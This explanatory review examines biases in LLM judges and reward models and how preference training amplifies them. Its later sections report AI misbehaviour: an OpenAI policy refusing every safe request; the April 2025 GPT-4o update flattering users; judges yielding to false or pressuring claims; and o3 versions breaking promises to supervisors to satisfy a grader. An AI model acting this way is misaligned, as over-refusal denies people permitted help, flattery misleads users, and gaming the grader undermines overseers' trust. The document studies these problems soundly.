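In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases, and used it to compare 11 LLM judges with seven reward models. They started with pairs of responses that people had already judged. For seven style biases, including length, formatting and a confident tone, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove the feature from the preferred response and add it to the rejected one. In other tests, they either told the judge that 90% of people preferred the worse response or added a statement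 of gender or race to the better one.

Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of a grader's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. The table shows a selection. "All biases" covers the 12 biases for LLM judges and the nine that apply to reward models.

| Grader | Length | Formatting | Sycophancy | All biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% | 10.2% |
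| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 39.7% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus 7B, a fine-tuned judge | 51.2% | 53.2% | 45.4% | 42.4% |
| Skywork reward model, Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | 22.2% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% | 11.4% |

The v0.2 Skywork model is one of the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. Its successor, which is the same size but was trained on a larger and more carefully filtered dataset, was about half as sensitive overall. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal such differences. Another reward model of that size was about as accurate as the successor on the original pairs (83.1% against 83.0%) but twice as sensitive (23.3%).

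The measure counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts this way, but it also changed 291 from wrong to right, so the edits lowered its accuracy relatively little. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, which is much stronger evidence of a bias.

Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, not people, to check that the better response was still better after the style and identity edits. The benchmark can therefore show that formatting changes a grader's verdict, but not whether it would have changed a labeller's. Given how strongly people preferred structured responses in the earlier study, some labellers might have switched too. People might also mark down an answer that opens with "I am a woman" because that is an odd thing for a chatbot to write.

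### Answer position as a tie-breaker

The order in which responses appear is a clear example of a cue irrelevant to their quality. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 judges on pairs of responses in both orders. On MT-Bench, where the prompt offered no tie option, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 97% of the time when the order stayed the same, but chose the same winner in only 82% of pairs after a swap. Judges were more consistent when one model's answers were much better than the other's.

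Part of that last result follows from how Shi and colleagues measured quality. They used the judge's own win rates, counting each pair with a changed verdict as half a win for each model. A judge that changed its verdict on every pair would give both models a 50% win rate and a quality gap of zero. If it kept the same winner on 60% of pairs, neither model's win rate could exceed 80%. Low consistency therefore keeps the measured gap small, whatever the real difference in quality.

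*Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion, using reviewers' scores as an outside measure of quality. A model compared pairs of scientific papers in both orders, and its verdicts were more consistent when the two papers' scores were further apart. The relationship was statistically significant but weak.

Judges that can declare a tie usually do so when the responses are identical. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude and DeepSeek called every identical pair a tie, and that order affected their verdicts only when one response had citation-like formatting. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), judges also called identical answers a tie, but most favoured the first of two similar answers from the same model. Position seems to matter most when a judge detects a difference but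 has no strong reason to prefer either response.

Norman and colleagues found that judges can repeat their verdicts almost perfectly and still favour one position, so this bias isn't the random tie-breaking that the theory of ties assumes. Instructions also affect it. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), adding a clause that favoured the second position cut a Qwen judge's leaning towards the first from 0.212 to 0.034.

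Order also affects people's ratings. Broukhim and colleagues showed people two responses one after the other, in balanced order, and the second got a rating about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. The effect was similar for text and audio. When people read the responses as text, their two ratings differed by an average of 3.3 points if they called the pair a tie and 41.7 points if they picked a winner. An order effect of 2.6 points could therefore decide a near-tie but would rarely reverse a clear preference. The effect may be different when labellers see both responses side by side, as they usually do.

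Judges probably did not learn their position habits directly from labellers like these. These labellers favoured the second response, while Mikhailov and colleagues found that their judges favoured the first. Mikhailov and colleagues' human labellers also chose the first response in 58% to 64% of untied judgments on most criteria, but the first responses may have been better. A single judge's lean can also vary between benchmarks. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly neutral on one benchmark and leaned towards the second response on the other, while GPT-4o leaned towards the first on both.

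Developers can remove most of the effect of response order by showing a judge the responses in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie, but this method doesn't work for length or tone, which are part of the response itself.

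## Experiments that change the labels, the labellers or the base model

A grader may agree with people because it was trained on their labels, or because its base model already agreed with them. To find out which, researchers have changed either the labellers, the labels or the base model, kept the rest of the training fixed, and checked how the grader's verdicts changed.

### New labellers from the same pool

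For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups that had supplied about the same amount of data. They trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out a different group each time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by labellers they had not. (An appendix gives the two figures the other way round, but the main text describes a small decrease for held-out labellers, which is also the more plausible result.)

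The labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so no model could have predicted every choice. If every pair split the labellers in the same proportions, the split would be about 84–16, and a model that always picked the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. If some pairs were unanimous and the rest split evenly, it would be right only 73% of the time. A loss of 2.8 points is small compared with a maximum accuracy in that range, and most of what the reward models had learned also held for labellers whose choices they had never seen.

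But these labellers had a lot in common. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers, given them the same instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Any habit shared by the whole pool would also appear in the held-out group, so it would not widen the gap. For example, the instructions told labellers to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this taught the reward model to favour hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed the factors involved.

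The team also hired labellers who had not gone through the screening and had supplied no training data. These labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the training labellers did, who preferred them 85% of the time. But the test compared finished policies that differed greatly in quality, so people with quite different priorities could agree about which answers were better.

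Changing the question labellers are asked can matter a great deal, as it did for Siththaranjan and colleagues' separate helpfulness and harmlessness models. To isolate the labellers' influence, researchers would need groups with different backgrounds or expertise to label the same pairs under the same instructions.

### Choosing pairs by how much people agree

Developers also decide which labelled pairs to train on. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested the effect of this choice using the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Among the pairs with many votes, two summaries of a post about a road trip received 11 votes each, while another pair split 22–0.

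The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a mixture that matched the range of agreement in the original data, and a random selection. They trained the same kind of reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The mixed set produced the most accurate model. The low-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate one, as we would expect if the labels on closely divided pairs are nearly random.

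The four models also rewarded different qualities. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
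| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The high-agreement pairs produced a model that tracked factual consistency well, while the mixed pairs produced one that better judged structure and choice of content. The researchers think people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on those pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. If they are right, filters like Nvidia's, which removed disputed pairs from HelpSteer2, can change which qualities a reward model rewards as well as reduce noise.

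The evidence for this is at most suggestive. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random set had nearly the same spread of agreement as the mixed set, yet its model's correlation with factual consistency was 0.69, compared with 0.35 for the mixed set's model. That difference is almost as large as the one between the mixed and high-agreement sets, so chance may explain much of the pattern.

### How firmly people hold their choices

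Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for it in preference labelling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, participants saw the selected response alone on a new page and were asked to explain why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, presented as their choice in the heading.

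People failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of their four swaps. One participant had picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate. Explanations written after an unnoticed swap were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write.

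The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because participants had already chosen and could no longer see the two responses side by side. Some may have forgotten which response they had picked, or noticed the swap but not objected. When questionnaire answers are included, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Someone who missed a swap might also make the same choice if asked again. The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* test this consistency more directly, and they were less stable for slight preferences than for strong ones.

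The experiment does cast doubt on the reasons people write for their choices. If people can readily justify a response they rejected, their explanations are weak evidence of why they chose the other one. This applies to the explanations in Community Alignment, which Movva and colleagues used to check their features.

Wu also tried a version of the swap on 15 LLM judges, calmly telling them they had chosen the other response. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Unlike the people, the judges still had access to their earlier answer. When that answer gave a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Judges gave in far more often when Wu stated their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, with a median rate of 91.4% across 13 models.

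### Reversing labels on purpose

A reward model learns from patterns across thousands of labels, so unreliable individual labels may do little harm. To measure how much label error training can tolerate, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The base models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma 2 2B, with about 2 billion.

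Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on unseen pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive to wrong labels. For DeBERTa, the gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and for Gemma, it halved at 32.6%.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts most of this. If a share q of labels favours response B, and someone reverses a random share s of all labels, the share favouring B becomes

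q′ = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s

For a pair that splits labellers 80–20, the ideal score gap is ln 4, or 1.39. Reversing 22% of the labels changes the split to 67–33 and halves the gap to ln 2, or 0.69. The gap halves at 15% for a 95–5 pair and at 25% for a nearly even one. But the response most labellers prefer keeps the higher score until half the labels are wrong, so a measure that checks only which response scores higher will barely change. DeBERTa's 16.3% fits this calculation. Gemma's 32.6% is above the 25% limit, so something else must have raised it, and Wu suggests that larger models resist corruption better.

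A model's verdicts can change while its accuracy stays nearly the same. The DeBERTa model trained with 10% of labels reversed disagreed with the uncorrupted model on 11% of test pairs, although some of those changes may be ordinary variation between training runs. The new verdicts were right almost as often as the old ones.

Wu then reversed 30% of the labels, chosen by the size of the score gap in each pair. Reversing the labels on pairs with the largest gaps left the signal mostly intact, while reversing those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. For DeBERTa, 23% of verdicts changed in the first case and 40% in the second. Wu concludes that errors on close calls do the most damage and are also the errors people are most likely to make.

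This result is surprising, since reversing every label on a 55–45 pair changes its ideal gap by only 0.4, compared with 5.9 for a 95–5 pair. It also doesn't show what happens on pairs that divide people, because Wu selected pairs by their score gaps, and *Diverging Preferences* found that small gaps do not identify contested pairs. People also don't reverse every close call. If they choose at random, about half of their labels go each way, and the result should be closer to that of Gooding and Mansoor's low-agreement set, which the model learned little from but which did not lead it to learn the opposite.

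Reversing half the labels left them with no information about which response people preferred, but the scores of models trained on them still tended to rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. (Wu contrasts this with 0.16 for the uncorrupted models, but that figure is an ordinary correlation, and the ordinary correlation for the models trained on half-reversed labels was 0.15.) When one of these models chose the best of up to 64 responses, its own scores for the chosen responses rose with the number of candidates, but the uncorrupted model rated them no better than random picks. A reward model's scores therefore follow patterns even when its labels carry no information about people's preferences, and those patterns must come from something else.

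### The same labels on different base models

One possible source is the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured its influence with exhaustive token search, a method some of them had introduced a year earlier. They asked a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer. This ranked every possible one-token answer, so the researchers didn't have to guess which ones to test.

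They then look up where words from two lists fall in the ranking. Psychologists compiled the lists to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

The team tested ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. It used 27 versions of the question about the best thing and 27 of the question about the worst. As answers to "the greatest thing", Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", so the models were not favouring certain words regardless of the question. On average, the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring answers still included more communion words (3.67) than agency words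 (2.33), while the Gemma-based models' included five communion words and no agency words.

The same difference was present before reward-model training. Christian and colleagues compared how likely the underlying language models were to give each answer, using

score = ½(p + q) × log(q / p)

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. The first factor keeps very rare tokens from dominating. A token with probabilities of 10% and 40% scores 0.35, while one with probabilities of one and four in a million has the same ratio but scores almost zero. Out of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

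These comparisons could still reflect differences in how developers trained their reward models. The team therefore trained its own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same labels and settings for both. On the 77,000 pairs in the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Training on these labels did change both models' scores. Gemma's rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while Llama's rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy".

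On another collection, the team varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. The gap shrank as the number grew, and about 100,000 pairs seemed enough to remove most of it. But in an exploratory test, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion words even more than Gemma's did, and its gap with Llama did not narrow during training on 106,000 Skywork pairs.

Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those models are not a clean test of whether more data helps, because their training objective included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

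### What one-word answers can show

Preference datasets mostly contain full responses to practical requests, so few pairs are likely to show whether "freedom" is a better one-word answer than "love". The test therefore reveals the base model's influence well, but probably exaggerates it for ordinary pairs. The team's earlier work found similar patterns in longer answers, though only up to about nine tokens. The controlled experiments used small models and trained only a limited set of added weights. Training all the weights might weaken the base model's influence. That influence might be stronger in larger models, since the difference between Llama and Gemma grew with size.

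Nobody asked the labellers the same questions, so the study can't show whether Llama's or Gemma's ranking is closer to theirs. If most labellers would answer "love", Gemma's initial leaning toward that word would make its reward model look more faithful for reasons unrelated to the labels.

The team's base models were versions of Llama and Gemma that their makers had already trained to follow instructions, partly on the makers' own preference data. That training could have produced the leanings, but the raw pretrained versions showed them too, so pretraining is the likelier source. Most of the Skywork labels came from ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, so Gemma's shift towards agency words on that data may partly reflect Llama 3's preferences rather than people's.

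The choice of base model seems to matter less for questions that the labels directly address. Buyl and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Mistral on labels about safety, and both reproduced most of the labellers' ranking of principles.

### Training a judge on human preferences

A strong general model can still lack the habits of a particular group of labellers when it is used as a judge. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer, a question that earlier training had probably covered very little.

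They took 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared every pair of positions, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once without. They answered six questions per pair, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall, and could always choose a tie. This produced 18,576 judgments, one per question for each comparison.

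The team trained Qwen3 8B, a small model, on four-fifths of the conversations and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often each judge's answer ("A", "B" or "tie") matched the person's.

| Judge | Marked as sponsored | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |
| Best of eight untrained leading models | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of the eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |

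The trained judge beat the vote of eight much larger models, so it learned some of what these people wanted from their labels that the general models had missed. But the results by type of answer show that much of the improvement came from a change in how often the judge chose each option. Before training on unmarked advertisements, Qwen3 8B leaned strongly towards the second response, matching 67% of people's B verdicts but only 12% of their A verdicts. The team trained it on each pair in both orders, which reduces such a lean regardless of what people prefer. Afterwards it matched 63% of B verdicts and 50% of A verdicts.

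The trained judge's whole lead over GPT-5.4 came from ties. On unmarked advertisements, when people picked a winner, GPT-5.4 matched about 60% of their verdicts and the trained judge matched 56%. When people declared a tie, GPT-5.4 matched them 3% of the time and the trained judge 53%. The trained judge beat Gemini 3.1 Pro both on ties and on pairs with a winner. GPT-5.4 remained slightly ahead of the trained judge on some questions about marked advertisements, including overall preference.

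The untrained judges also differed from people in where they preferred the advertisement to appear. Ai and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model with ties to each rater's overall preferences and scaled the four positions' strengths to add up to 1. When the advertisement was marked, people preferred the end position, which had a strength of 0.36, and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred it much more strongly, at 0.85. When the advertisement was unmarked, people slightly preferred a late position inside the answer, and the end position's strength fell to 0.28, but Claude still preferred the end, at 0.69.

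Each question had only one label, so the data don't show how often a second person would have agreed with the first. The trained judge's 56% could therefore be close to the highest achievable agreement or well below it. The test used new conversations but the same group of people, as did the InstructGPT test that produced the 72.4% figure, so it is unknown whether the judge would agree with another group.

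### Where the labels run out

A simplified calculation shows how labels and base model can share control. Suppose 60% of the labels that bear on some question favour one side, but the base model starts with a score gap of 1 towards the other. Write d for the score gap in the labels' direction, so that d starts at −1. To represent the pull of the starting point, add a penalty of 5(d + 1)² to the total Bradley–Terry loss. Training then ends at these values:

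| Labels that bear on the question | Final gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −0.73 |
| 100 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 |
| Unlimited | 0.41 |

With 10 labels, the reward model's preference still matches the base model's rather than that of most labellers. With 100 it has no clear preference, and with 1,000 it nearly reproduces the labellers' split. The size of the penalty is arbitrary, and most training has no such penalty, but starting from the base model and making limited changes to it has a similar effect. The result depends on how many labels bear on the question. A dataset of 100,000 pairs may contain thousands that compare a list with a paragraph but none that compare independence with family ties.

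Labels may provide little information about a topic because the topic is missing from the data, because both responses in every pair take the same side, or because labellers are so evenly divided that their votes nearly cancel out. When labellers are evenly divided, the base model's leaning can turn the split into a clear preference. The training objective also matters, as the work on distributional reward models showed.

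Developers can look for areas that the labels cover thinly by training reward models from two different base models on the same labels. Where the reward models' judgments differ consistently across repeated runs, the labels did not fully determine the judgments of at least one of them. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels determined the judgments, because the two base models may have shared the same tendency before reward training.

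## What happens when a model is trained to please the grader

A slight bias in a grader rarely matters when one of the two responses being compared is clearly better. It matters more once developers train a policy on the grader's scores, because the policy can learn to put whatever earns a slightly higher score into nearly every response.

### How a slight lean becomes a habit

Developers usually reward a policy for high scores but penalise it for moving away from the model it started as. Training then tries to maximise

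average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a proof that the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

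where π₀(y) is the response's probability under the starting model and r(y) is its score. For any two responses, training therefore multiplies the starting odds by exp(score gap / β).

Suppose the starting model adds a warning about eviction to half of its letters for tenants, and 55% of labellers prefer the letter with the warning. An accurate reward model scores that version 0.2 higher.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Letters with the warning |
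|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

At a β of 1, the policy adds the warning exactly as often as labellers prefer it. At lower values it exaggerates their preference, even though the reward model's scores are correct. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model had added the warning to only 1% of letters, the trained policy would add it to 36% at a β of 0.05. The value of β means little by itself, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

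Real training only approximates this optimum, which is also the target of DPO. Policies can also learn to score well with a grader without writing better responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) links this risk to training without the penalty.

### Familiar text as a tie-breaker

Chatbots often give nearly the same answer every time to a request with many good answers, such as one for a joke about coffee. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this loss of variety to labellers, who they argue prefer familiar text. They model the reward as

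r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y) + a constant for each prompt

where r_true is the response's real usefulness. The probability that a base model gives the text stands in for its familiarity, and α is the weight that labellers give to familiarity.

To estimate α, the team used the separate correctness and helpfulness ratings in Nvidia's HelpSteer data. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and fitted

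P(response 1 is rated more helpful) = σ(α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))

where ℓ is a response's average log-probability per token. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more familiar than its rival was therefore rated more helpful about 59% of the time. When the team used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

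Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Clear, well-organised text may be easier for a base model to predict, in which case α partly measures a preference for good writing. The data show that people favour predictable text among answers they consider equally correct, but not that familiarity is the reason.

Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

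If several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and only π₀(y)^γ distinguishes them. Suppose a starting model tells four equally good jokes with these probabilities, and α is 0.1:

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| β = 0.1, so γ = 2 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| β = 0.025, so γ = 5 | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.1% |

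The labellers' slight preference for familiar text breaks the tie, and a weak penalty lets the first joke crowd out the rest.

The measured α of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, the equivalent α is 0.0057. At a β of 0.1, this gives a γ of about 1.06, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7. The regression supports the direction of the effect but implies much milder sharpening for long responses than the formula might suggest.

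Fine-tuning also does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's output can end up less or more varied than the text it should imitate, depending on the model and the dataset.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was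 slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI is less certain about the cause. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable responses. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not report a version trained without the user ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

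Such a change could have a large effect. Suppose, for example, that the main signal lowers the score of a flattering response by 0.5 and user ratings raise it by 0.4, for a total of −0.1. If the starting model flatters half the time and β is 0.05, the trained policy flatters 12% of the time. If the main signal's weight then falls by 30%, the total becomes +0.05 and the policy flatters 73% of the time, although nobody's preferences have changed.

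LLM judges, like user ratings, are a possible source of flattery. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting experiments, the judges favoured flattery more than human labellers did.

### Labellers' habits in safety training

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI report that some labellers ranking responses to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere. The researchers blame vague instructions, which leave labellers to rely on their own biases. They don't report how common this preference was or whether a trained model learned it.

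In the other case, the first policy trained with the human safety data refused every safe request in the team's evaluation, though no labeller had expressed a preference for such refusals. Labellers had instructions to rank refusals of safe requests low, but only a third of the safe requests came with a refusal to rank. The data therefore contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The resulting reward model scored refusals of safe requests almost as high as helpful answers, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training data.

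Nearly equal scores don't fully explain the result, because under the formula for the best policy they would leave the starting model's mix of answers and refusals almost unchanged. The policy probably also learned to refuse safe requests from its training on unsafe ones, where refusals scored well.

Mu and colleagues then added a refusal, marked as a poor response, to every safe request in the data and retrained both models. In a human evaluation, the new policy refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 2% for a policy trained only on helpfulness data. As an alternative, the team had a language model check responses against specific written rules, such as one against judgmental-sounding refusals, and added the result to the helpfulness score during training. The policy trained this way refused 3% of safe requests but produced unsafe content slightly more often than the policy trained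 on human safety labels (2.7% against 0%).

### Overused words

Language models use some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", much more than people do. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether preference training could be the cause. They used two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, one from before preference training and one from after, to continue the same 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The later version had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

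The researchers then tested whether people prefer text with these overused words. They had the later version of Llama write many abstracts from the same keywords, then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract contained more of the words. They left out abstracts with the best-known "AI words". They recruited 400 participants from regions including Africa and Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire labellers in the Global South. After they removed inattentive participants and rushed answers, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more overused words.

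A preference that small could in principle produce a strong habit. It corresponds to a score gap of about 0.10, which at a β of 0.02 would multiply the odds of using the favoured style by more than 100. But the evidence for the preference is weak. The main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but they used it to test whether the preference rate differs from zero, not from 50%. The regression estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 55%.

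"Nuanced", the word whose use grew most, doesn't fit the explanation well either. Participants chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers suggest that participants may have come to associate the word with AI. If so, their choices can't show what Meta's labellers preferred when they made theirs.

### Acting on what the grader is said to want

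A policy might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that, a tendency called reward-seeking. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what developers want, because a reward-seeking policy then behaves like any other well-trained one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore set up conflicts between what the grader rewards and what developers want. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a single training run, which did not include safety training.

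In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. In a coding task, each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it would fail the task if it kept the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

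| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The team found a similar pattern with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leaders more strongly than earlier versions did. When the documents instead described a conflict between the preferences of users and leaders, the results changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents.

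The rise was clearer in some tests than in others, and the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders. The grader in the documents was an automated code checker, not a reward model built from human labels, so the study provides only indirect evidence about labellers' tastes. But it raises the possibility that a policy acts on a mistaken idea of what its grader rewards, producing behaviour that reflects neither the labels nor the scores.

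### One habit, several possible causes

Under the formula for the best policy, very different training histories can produce a deployed model that flatters its users in 88% of its responses.

| Possible cause | Labellers who prefer flattery | Score advantage for flattery | β | Flattery before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimisation of a slight preference | 55% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Weaker optimisation of a clear preference | 73% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
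| An error in the grader | 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| A habit of the starting model | 50% | 0 | Any | 88% |

The model's behaviour alone can't show which row is right, and several causes can act together. Knowing that the grader agrees with the labellers isn't enough either, because Buyl and colleagues found that policies ranked principles differently from the labellers even when the reward models had largely matched the labellers' rankings.

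To separate the causes, developers would have to ask the original labellers about pairs that differ only in the habit, check the grader's scores on the same pairs, and train policies from the same starting model at several values of the penalty strength β. OpenAI reported none of these results for the GPT-4o update, and Juzek and Ward had to use new participants in place of Meta's labellers. Mu and colleagues came closest, because they could inspect the reward model's scores, change the data and retrain. The universal refusals then disappeared, which suggests that the mix of examples was a cause, but they didn't vary β to see how much optimisation had added.
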